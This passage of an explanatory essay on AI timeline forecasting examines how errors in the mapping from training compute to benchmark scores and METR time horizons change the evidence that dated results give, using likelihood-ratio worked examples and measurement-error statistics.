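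Open models offer the clearest check. The best documented one in Pimpale and colleagues' data is Qwen2.5 72B, which Alibaba trained on 18 trillion tokens, using about 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It scored 73% on BIG-Bench Hard, the benchmark Epoch AI used for its overall fit.

The logit is 0.99 at 73% and 1.39 at 80%. If it rises by about 0.65 per OOM, as Denain's slopes on other benchmarks suggest, a similar model would need another 0.6 OOMs to reach 80%, or about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, which is half of Epoch AI's central estimate. Scaled compute would be somewhat lower, because Alibaba used far more text per parameter than is most efficient.

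By this rough check, the forecast was about right or slightly too low. The difference is small compared with the effect of post-training. WizardLM 70B, a version of Llama 2 70B fine-tuned by other developers, scored 56% on BIG-Bench Hard, while Meta's chat version scored 30% with the same pre-training compute. Any error in the forecast therefore comes from the mapping between compute and scores, most likely because training recipes have improved since 2023, which a curve fitted to older models could not include.

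### Ruan and colleagues' preregistered curves

Ruan and colleagues preregistered their curves, and 20 newer models scored close to them. This is a stricter test than a back-test, where a researcher who already knows the results can choose settings that fit them, even unintentionally.

One of the 20, Llama 3.1 405B, used about 450 times as much compute as the largest model in the main fit. But the formula's inputs were its scores on standard benchmarks, not its compute. Some of the predictions were also easy, because a model this strong could be expected to score almost 100% on the arithmetic tasks.

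The result therefore supports predicting scores from ability, but not predicting ability from compute. Elicitation hardly affected the result, because the researchers used base models and the same kind of prompt throughout.

### The time horizon at the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report, predicted the longest 50% time horizon that METR would measure by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. Claude Opus 4.5, the leader at the time, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. Continuing that trend would have given somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, but she chose 24 because growth seemed to have sped up recently.

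Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. More than half of the doublings Cotra had expected for the year had already happened. In Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), she called her forecast much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it. She gave less weight to the 12-hour estimate than to the individual results, in which Opus 4.6 had succeeded at least once on 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours.

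She also gave a reason to expect the horizon to grow faster than before. People can't usefully split a one-hour debugging task among several workers, but they can split a month-long project into parts. If most very long projects are collections of shorter tasks, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of almost any length. She doubted that this would work completely, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

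Faisal reports a horizon of one working week, or roughly 40 hours, from METR's November update, which falls between her two forecasts. It is 1.7 times her January median and at her 80th percentile. Her revised forecast was 2.5 times the reported horizon with about six weeks of the year left, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months, those weeks would add only about 13 hours. The horizon was still growing exponentially, with no clear sign of the sudden rise that her argument about splitting up projects allowed for.

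Cotra's January miss came from the growth rate she chose, since she did not use a compute forecast. She predicted a rise from 5 hours to 24 in a year, which is nearly fivefold. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent rate at about tenfold a year, and the rise to 40 hours by November was about eightfold. METR had also added much longer tasks by then, so part of the gap may come from the new measurements.

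## How do errors in the compute-to-score mapping change what a dated result says about timelines?

Mapping errors usually weaken the evidence that a dated score gives about timelines, and they can reverse it. In a simple hypothetical example, a score favours short timelines by 29 to 1 if the forecaster knows the mapping exactly, by about 6 to 1 with the error typical of a broad benchmark, and by less than 2 to 1 with the larger error plausible for a narrow one. If models need only a tenth of the compute the forecaster assumed for each score, the same result favours long timelines. Forecasters can allow for such errors, but only by relying on what they already know about how the mapping fails beyond existing models.

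### The likelihood ratio on the logit scale

Let x be the log₁₀ of the effective compute behind the best model on some date, and y the logit of that model's benchmark score. The derivation has four steps:

1. Each timeline hypothesis gives a bell curve (normal distribution) for x. Short timelines centre it on μ₁ and long timelines on μ₂. The standard deviation σ is the same for both.
2. The mapping is a straight line in logits plus an error: y = b(x − x₀) + e. Here x₀ is the log compute at which models score 50%, and e is a normal error with mean zero and standard deviation τ.
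3. Adding the two sources of uncertainty gives a normal distribution for y. Its mean is m₁ = b(μ₁ − x₀) under short timelines and m₂ = b(μ₂ − x₀) under long ones, and its variance is b²σ² + τ² under both.
4. Dividing one normal density by the other and taking logarithms gives

ln LR = (m₁ − m₂) × (y − (m₁ + m₂)/2) / (b²σ² + τ²)

The evidence grows with the gap between the two predictions and with the distance of the observed logit from their midpoint, and shrinks as the total variance grows.

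Suppose short timelines expect 10^28.0 effective FLOP on the date and long timelines expect 10^27.4, with σ = 0.3. The mapping is y = 1.2 × (x − 27.5), and the best model scores 70%. The predicted logits are 0.60 and −0.12, which correspond to scores of 65% and 47%. The observed logit is 0.85, and the midpoint of the predictions is 0.24. If the mapping has no error, then

ln LR = 0.72 × 0.61 / 0.13 = 3.4

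and the likelihood ratio is about 29. Someone who started at even odds would end up 97% sure of short timelines.

Owen's average back-test error of six points implies a standard deviation of about 7.5 points, which equals 0.30 logits at a score of 50% and 0.36 at 70%. If the mapping error τ is 0.33 logits, the likelihood ratio falls to about 6, which raises a 50% prior to 86%. If τ is 0.8, the ratio is about 1.8 and the same prior rises only to 64%.

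Dividing the mapping error τ by the slope converts it into orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute. An error of 0.33 logits is equivalent to 0.28 OOMs, about as much as the uncertainty in compute. An error of 0.8 logits is equivalent to 0.67 OOMs, more than the 0.6 OOMs that separate the hypotheses.

The score of 70% is also stronger evidence than a forecaster should expect, because it is above both predictions. A score of 65%, the prediction under short timelines, gives ratios of 7.4, 3.0 and 1.4 for the three sizes of error. So even if short timelines are true, one benchmark result will usually give only moderate evidence for them.

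### When the whole curve is in the wrong place

The error e is as likely to be positive as negative. But if the forecaster's estimate of effective compute leaves out improvements in training recipes, every new model will score above the old curve. The table shows the likelihood ratio for the same score of 70% if models reach each score with less compute than the forecaster assumed.

| Mapping error τ | Curve as assumed | Half an OOM less compute needed | One OOM less compute needed |
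|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 to 1 for short | About 1 | 27 to 1 for long |
| 0.33 | 6 to 1 for short | About 1 | 6 to 1 for long |
| 0.8 | 1.8 to 1 for short | About 1 | 1.7 to 1 for long |

If the curve is off by half an OOM, the correct predictions are 77% for short timelines and 62% for long timelines, and a result of 70% lies almost exactly between them. If it is off by a full OOM, the correct predictions are 86% for short timelines and 75% for long timelines, so a result of 70% is below both and points to less compute.

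Shifts of this size are realistic. The forecast for SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold was 54%, and the actual score was 76.4%. The forecast was therefore 1.0 logits too low, which corresponds to 0.85 OOMs of compute on this curve. A forecaster who sets τ = 0 and misplaces the curve by that much will be very confident in the wrong answer. With a larger τ, the result will still favor the wrong answer, but the forecaster will be less confident in it.

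Very surprising scores need extra care because the normal distribution treats large errors as nearly impossible. If the best model scored 95% in the invented case, the formula with τ = 0.33 would favour short timelines by about 3,500 to 1, even though that score is almost five standard deviations above what short timelines predict. It is far more plausible that the mapping is wrong, for example because of leaked test questions or a new training method.

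Suppose the forecaster allows a 10% chance that the mapping has broken, in which case its error has a standard deviation of 2 logits. The likelihood ratio then falls from 3,500 to 1.6 for a score of 95%, but only from 6.3 to 5.5 for a score of 70%. An ordinary result is therefore stronger evidence about timelines than a very surprising one, which is mostly evidence about the mapping.

### When both hypotheses expect the same compute

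If μ₁ equals μ₂, then m₁ equals m₂, and the formula gives a likelihood ratio of 1 for every score. The ratio is 1 for hypotheses that differ only in how much compute AGI requires, such as Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors, unless the compute-to-score mapping depends on that requirement.

A forecaster may believe that, at a given level of training compute, the best model scores higher if AGI requires less compute. Suppose two hypotheses both predict 10^27.7 FLOP on the date of the result, but AGI takes 10^30 FLOP under one and 10^34 under the other. If each order of magnitude less compute that AGI requires adds 0.12 to the logit of the best model's score, the predicted logits differ by 0.48. If they are 0.48 and 0, a score of 70% with τ = 0.33 gives a likelihood ratio of 3.4 in favor of the lower requirement. A forecaster who gives equal weight to an effect of 0.12 and to no effect gets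 a ratio of 1.8.

The whole argument depends on the 0.12, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate it. Every model so far comes from a world with a single, unknown compute requirement for AGI, so the data contain no variation in that requirement from which to measure its effect. Past scores also fix the curve over the range that models have already covered, so the two hypotheses can differ only in how the curve continues beyond that range, where evidence is scarcest.

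### How noisy compute estimates flatten the slope

Noise in the scores makes a fitted slope less precise, but on average leaves it correct. Noise in the compute estimates makes the slope too shallow. If the true values of log compute vary across models with variance Var(x), and the estimates add independent errors with variance Var(u), the fitted slope is on average

fitted slope = λ × true slope, where λ = Var(x) / (Var(x) + Var(u))

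Noise in the horizontal variable spreads the points sideways without moving them up or down, so the best-fit line through them is flatter. Epidemiologists call this attenuation because it weakens the apparent effect of anything they measure badly. *Accounting for measurement error to assess the effect of air pollution* derives it for estimates of people's exposure to pollutants.

We can roughly estimate λ using Epoch AI's *Estimation*. Epoch AI labels each compute figure in its database to indicate its 90% confidence interval. The interval extends a factor of 3 either way for "Confident" figures, 10 for "Likely" ones, and 31 for "Speculative" ones. GPT-4's figure is "Speculative" because it relies on secondhand reports of training time and hardware. The table converts each label to a standard deviation and shows what fraction of the true slope a fit would recover if every model had that label.

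| Label | Standard deviation of the error | Slope kept if compute varies by 0.6 OOMs between models | Slope kept if compute varies by 1.5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.30 OOMs | 80% | 96% |
| Likely | 0.61 OOMs | 49% | 86% |
| Speculative | 0.91 OOMs | 30% | 73% |

Errors in compute estimates distort the mapping most when the sample consists of recent frontier models. These models differ little in compute, so Var(x) is small, and their developers disclose little, so Var(u) is large. A sample that spans many orders of magnitude of compute is affected much less, but it mixes old training recipes with new ones.

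A flattened slope matters because a forecaster extrapolates along it. In the invented case, suppose the fitted models centre on 10²⁶ FLOP, where the curve correctly gives a score of 14%, but noise has cut the slope from 1.2 to 0.59. The flattened curve then predicts 35% under short timelines and 27% under long ones, instead of 65% and 47%. If the best model scores 47%, as long timelines predict on the true curve, then with τ = 0.33 the true curve favours long timelines by 3 to 1. The flattened curve favours short timelines by more than 5 to 1, because 47% is above both of its predictions and closer to the short-timelines one. A careful forecaster would notice that the points scatter more widely around the flattened curve and raise τ to about 0.6, but the result would still favour short timelines by nearly 2 to 1.

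The flattened line is right for predicting the score of another model from the same population whose compute estimate is equally noisy. A timeline model's forecast is different because it concerns the compute developers will actually use, which is usually far more than existing models used.

Some errors in compute don't flatten the slope. If a forecaster gives every undisclosed model from one company that company's average compute, and the average is right, the true values scatter around the assigned one. This is called Berkson error. *Measurement error in time-series analysis*, a simulation study of air pollution data, notes that it doesn't bias the slope of a simple linear regression. In a regression with several inputs, an error that does flatten one slope can also distort the others. Compute rises with release date, so noise in the compute values may cause a fit that uses both to attribute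 some of compute's effect to date.

A forecaster who knows the size of the noise can correct the fitted slope by dividing it by λ. This correction is exact on average for a straight-line fit to logits. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* warns that it is only approximate for logistic regression, which forecasters use to fit individual right and wrong answers.

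Simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX) is another way to correct the slope. The forecaster adds extra noise to the compute estimates, measures how the slope falls, and extrapolates the trend back to zero noise. In the example above, the slope is 0.59 with the existing noise and would be 0.39 with twice as much noise variance. A straight line through those points gives 0.79 at zero noise, well short of the true 1.2, because the slope follows a curve as noise increases. METR applied SIMEX to noise in its task lengths and found the method similarly sensitive. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the effect on Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ranged from no change to a 150% increase.

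### Scores close to the floor or the ceiling

The logit scale stretches the ends of the score range, so small errors there become large ones. Suppose a forecaster assumes a ceiling of 100% on a test whose answer key limits any model to 97%. At a score of 50%, correcting the ceiling raises the logit by 0.06. At 95%, it raises the logit by 0.92, which is equivalent to 0.77 OOMs of compute on the invented curve.

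An error in the assumed floor also changes the logit. On a four-option test with an assumed floor of 25%, a score of 30% has a logit of −2.6. If the floor is actually 29%, which is what tiny models score on ARC Easy, the logit is −4.2.

Large errors in the answer key matter even for mid-range scores. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath's first version, Epoch AI sets the maximum score at 60%. A raw score of 50% has a logit of 0, but rescaling it to that maximum gives a logit of 1.6. With a slope of 1.2 logits per OOM, using the raw score would underestimate compute by 1.3 OOMs.

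A nearly saturated test also has little power to separate hypotheses. A gap of 0.72 logits is 18 points in the invented case, from 47% to 65%, but about two points near the top of the scale, from 96% to 98%. On a test of 200 questions, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 1.2 points at that level, and errors in the mapping or the answer key add to the uncertainty.

### Five benchmarks are not five pieces of evidence

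Developers publish many scores at once, but multiplying the scores' likelihood ratios gives the wrong result because the errors are not independent. If a model scores 70% on five benchmarks like the one in the invented case, each with a ratio of about 6, multiplying gives more than 9,000 to 1.

The standard correction for clustered data gives the number of independent observations that k correlated ones are worth:

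effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the errors. *Hierarchical statistical techniques are necessary to draw reliable conclusions* explains it with heart cells. If an experimenter takes 20 cells from each of 10 rats, and the correlation within a rat is 0.5, the 200 cells are worth about 19 independent ones. Five benchmarks whose mapping errors correlate at 0.8 are worth 5/4.2, or about 1.2.

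The five scores also share the uncertainty about compute, because they all come from one training run. Allowing for both shared sources of error, together they give a ratio of about 7, compared with 6 from a single score. Even if the mapping errors were fully independent, the ratio would be only 18. Adding more benchmarks could not raise it above 29, the ratio with no mapping error, because more tests of one model cannot show whether it had an unusual amount of compute for its date.

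Two findings suggest that mapping errors are highly correlated. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, with 0.79 within a subject category and 0.68 across categories. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that all 28 pairwise correlations among eight benchmarks were positive. However, these are correlations between scores, and the mapping error is only what remains of a score after allowing for compute. Part of the correlation between scores comes from later models having more compute and beating earlier ones at almost everything.

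But that remainder is probably shared too. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in benchmark scores, a second of borderline significance, and little else beyond noise. If ability is close to one-dimensional, a training recipe that lifts a model above the compute curve on one benchmark will do the same on most others. Models that score high on the second component do relatively well on agentic tasks and relatively poorly on vision and mathematics, so five agentic benchmarks would share that source of error too. To measure ρ, a forecaster would have to fit a compute curve to each benchmark and correlate the gaps between scores and curves across benchmarks.

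METR says that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than its estimates for single models, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. If a set of tasks happens to suit AI, it raises every model's horizon. This shared error mostly cancels when a forecaster compares two models, but not when they compare a horizon with a fixed threshold.

### The best of many attempts

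A published score is often the highest of several. Chatbot Arena is the source of the Elo ratings in the SWE-bench forecast. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few favoured companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several variants privately and publish only the best. In a simulation, testing ten variants raised the highest rating by about 100 points, enough to make a model look as if it would win 64% of comparisons against an equally good one.

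The same thing happens on the logit scale. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. If scores across ten variants or settings have a standard deviation of 0.3 logits, the best one is on average 0.46 logits above the mean. Subtracting this from the observed 0.85 in the invented case reduces the ratio from 6 to about 1.5.

This correction is needed only if the mapping was fitted to ordinary scores. If every score in the fit is also the best of ten, the curve already includes the bias. But the fit can mislead if the amount of selection changes over time. For its capabilities index, Epoch AI groups models with the same name and release date and takes the highest score across evaluation settings such as thinking effort. Models from 2023 had few such settings and recent ones have many, so the advantage of picking the best has probably grown.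 A forecaster who ignored this would attribute part of the resulting score growth to compute.

### Using the same scores twice

Some compute figures are inferred from benchmark scores. When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI fits sigmoid curves to models with known compute and finds the compute at which the curves match that model's scores. Epoch AI says that anyone studying how scores relate to compute should exclude these estimates, and its database has a field for filtering them out.

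In the invented case, the forecaster counts the same score twice. Reading the curve backwards from a score of 70% gives 10^28.2 FLOP. The forecaster records this as an estimate of the model's compute, notes that it agrees with short timelines, and updates by a factor of about 6. The forecaster then updates by about 6 again because the score itself also agrees with short timelines. The combined update is a factor of 39 from one observation.

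Fitting the curve to the same score used to test the timelines makes the test circular. Suppose the forecaster shifts the curve so that it passes through the new score at the compute implied by short timelines. Short timelines then predict the score perfectly, and the likelihood ratio favours them by 3 to 1 whatever the score was. The ratio favours long timelines by 3 to 1 if the forecaster uses the compute they imply, and it is 1 if the forecaster uses the midpoint. In each case the ratio reflects only the assumption about compute. A similar circularity arises when a forecaster calculates effective compute from the capability it is meant to predict.

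### Averaging over uncertain mappings

The most direct remedy is to account for uncertainty in the curve. A forecaster assigns probabilities to many values of its slope and position, calculates the likelihood of the score under each, and takes the probability-weighted average. If the slope has standard error s, uncertainty in the slope adds roughly s²d² to the variance of a forecast d OOMs beyond the centre of the fitted data.

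In the invented case, the fitted models centre on 10²⁶ FLOP, and the midpoint between the hypotheses is 1.7 OOMs higher. With s = 0.2, this distance adds 0.12 to the variance and lowers the ratio from 6 to 3.4. If the midpoint were 4 OOMs above the fitted models, the ratio would be only 1.6, so distant forecasts give weak evidence even when the curve fits past results very well.

The likelihoods under each hypothesis have to be averaged over the possible curves before one average is divided by the other. For the three curves in the earlier table, with τ = 0.33 and equal weights, the average likelihood of a 70% score is almost the same under both hypotheses, so the ratio is about 1.0. Averaging the three curves' separate ratios, about 6, 1 and 1/6, instead gives 2.5 in favour of short timelines. This is wrong because it treats the three curves as equally good explanations of the score whichever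 hypothesis is true.

Averaging includes only the curves that the forecaster has thought of. If all of them depend on training recipes staying the same, the average does too.

### A term for what the mapping leaves out

Engineers and climate scientists face the same problem when they fit a simulation to measurements. Kennedy and O'Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, proposed adding a term for the simulation's own inadequacy:

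observation = simulation(x, θ) + δ(x) + noise

Here θ stands for the simulation's adjustable parameters and δ(x) is the model discrepancy, the gap that remains even with the best parameters. Since nobody knows the shape of δ(x), Kennedy and O'Hagan represented it as a random smooth curve (a Gaussian process) and learned it from the data along with θ.

*Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) shows why such errors matter with a simple machine. In the model, output is β times effort. The true β is 0.65, but friction wastes a larger share of the effort as effort rises, so actual output is 0.65x/(1 + 0.05x), where x is effort. Fitting the straight line to efforts between 0.1 and 4 gives the following estimates of β.

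| Number of measurements | Estimate of β | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.562 | 0.029 |
| 31 | 0.570 | 0.017 |
| 91 | 0.571 | 0.012 |
| Unlimited | 0.565 | 0 |

With more data, the analyst becomes more confident in the wrong number. The answer also depends on where the measurements lie, and with unlimited data between 2 and 6, it is 0.529. A forecaster who fits a compute curve to hundreds of old models risks the same false precision, because adding more old models can't teach the forecaster how new ones will differ.

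Adding the discrepancy term makes the range of plausible values for β much wider and stops it from narrowing around the wrong value, though in O'Hagan's example the range still excludes 0.65. Predictions within the range of the data become good and improve with more data, but predictions far outside it do not, because the data contain no information about the discrepancy there. The data alone cannot determine how much of the pattern comes from β and how much from the discrepancy, because for any value of β, some discrepancy curve reproduces the measurements exactly.

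Prior knowledge can help choose between explanations that fit the data equally well. O'Hagan got better results after specifying that friction causes no loss at zero effort and a greater loss as effort grows. *Bayesian Model Calibration for Extrapolative Prediction via Gibbs Posteriors* (2019) states that the only way to reduce the bias is to know the form of the discrepancy beforehand.

Training recipes tend to improve, so new models should score above a compute-to-score curve fitted to old ones, and the gap should grow over time. In the invented example, a discrepancy with a mean of 0.3 logits and a standard deviation of 0.4 reduces the ratio from 6 to 1.7. Most of that reduction comes from the mean, which the forecaster has to judge because the old scores don't show how much future recipes will improve.

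*Implicit and explicit treatments of model error in numerical simulation* (2025) recommends fitting several kinds of output at once, which helps separate the effect of the parameters from the discrepancy. For AI models, these outputs might be pre-training loss, benchmark scores and time horizons. Pre-training loss is the most useful addition because post-training does not affect it. Several benchmarks that share an error would add much less.

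### Testing on held-out benchmarks

A forecaster can also set aside some results, fit the mapping to the rest, and measure τ from the errors in predicting the held-out results. METR did this for its time-horizon curves. It removed one family of related tasks at a time, fitted each AI model's curve to the other tasks, and predicted the missing results. It left out whole families because tasks in the same family can be so alike that the result on one reveals the result on another.

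The version in which all AI models share one slope predicted best. Fitting a separate slope to each model apparently added more noise than information. A forecaster with only a few scores per model family should probably also share slopes.

Holding out benchmarks guards against using the same data twice and against curves with too many parameters. It is a weaker check on predictions about future models, because a held-out benchmark usually comes from the same period and the same models as the others, so it shares their training recipes and much of their error. To estimate τ for next year's models, the forecaster also has to hold out the latest models.

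### Rival curves for METR's time horizons

The forum post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reanalyzed METR's results and shows that curves fitting the same data can be far apart. It fitted one statistical model to all the task results at once, giving each AI an ability and each task a difficulty that depends partly on the task's length. It then tried four shapes for the growth of ability over time, using data up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. A linear trend in ability means the time horizon grows exponentially. The quadratic trend speeds up, the power law can speed up or slow down, and the saturating curve levels off.

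The four curves differed by at most about six points on a standard measure of how well they predict data points left out of the fit. The post treats this as no real difference. The table gives the average date at which each curve reaches two time horizons at 50% reliability.

| Growth of ability | One-month horizon | 95% interval | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | March 2028 to May 2029 | July 2032 |
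| Quadratic | November 2027 | March 2027 to October 2028 | December 2029 |
| Power law | January 2028 | May 2027 to January 2029 | June 2030 |
| Saturating | Almost never | – | Almost never |

These data therefore give a likelihood ratio close to 1 between steady and accelerating growth. A forecaster who began with an 80% probability of steady growth should still be at about 80%. The post also tried a curve that becomes infinite on a particular date, and the data hardly changed the prior estimate of that date.

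The power law could have fit growth either slower or faster than exponential, but the data gave no support to slower growth. A METR researcher replied that some of the curves would fit badly if the data went back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law would fit best. The post's author refitted all the available data and found even smaller differences, of about three points. However, no single smooth curve describes the whole period well, because growth visibly changes pace around 2024.

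Whether a future result could separate the curves depends on its date. If the intervals in the table are treated as normal distributions, a one-month horizon in November 2027, when the quadratic curve predicts it, would favour that curve over the linear one by about 37 to 1. Allowing for METR's usual uncertainty of a factor of two would reduce this to about 14 to 1. If models reached that horizon in April 2028, halfway between the two curves' average dates, the ratio would be about 1.

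As the post says, the intervals are probably too narrow because it treats METR's human completion times as exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of 4.

The choice of statistical model also changes the length of the estimated horizon. METR estimated an 80% horizon of 42 minutes for what was probably Claude Opus 4.5. The post's model gives about 110 minutes for a task of average difficulty for its length, but about 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because some tasks of a given length are far harder for AI than others. A statistician who works with METR built a similar model, also for randomly picked tasks, and got horizons about twice as long as METR's. He suggested that the post's 5-minute figure was so low because its model treated errors in researchers' guesses of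 task length as real differences in difficulty.

These disagreements about level shift the dates less than the choice of curve does. Switching from average tasks to random ones delays the 125-year horizon at 80% reliability by about one year on the accelerating curves and 1.7 years on the linear one. Switching from the quadratic curve to the linear one delays it by nearly three years for average tasks and more than three and a half years for random ones.
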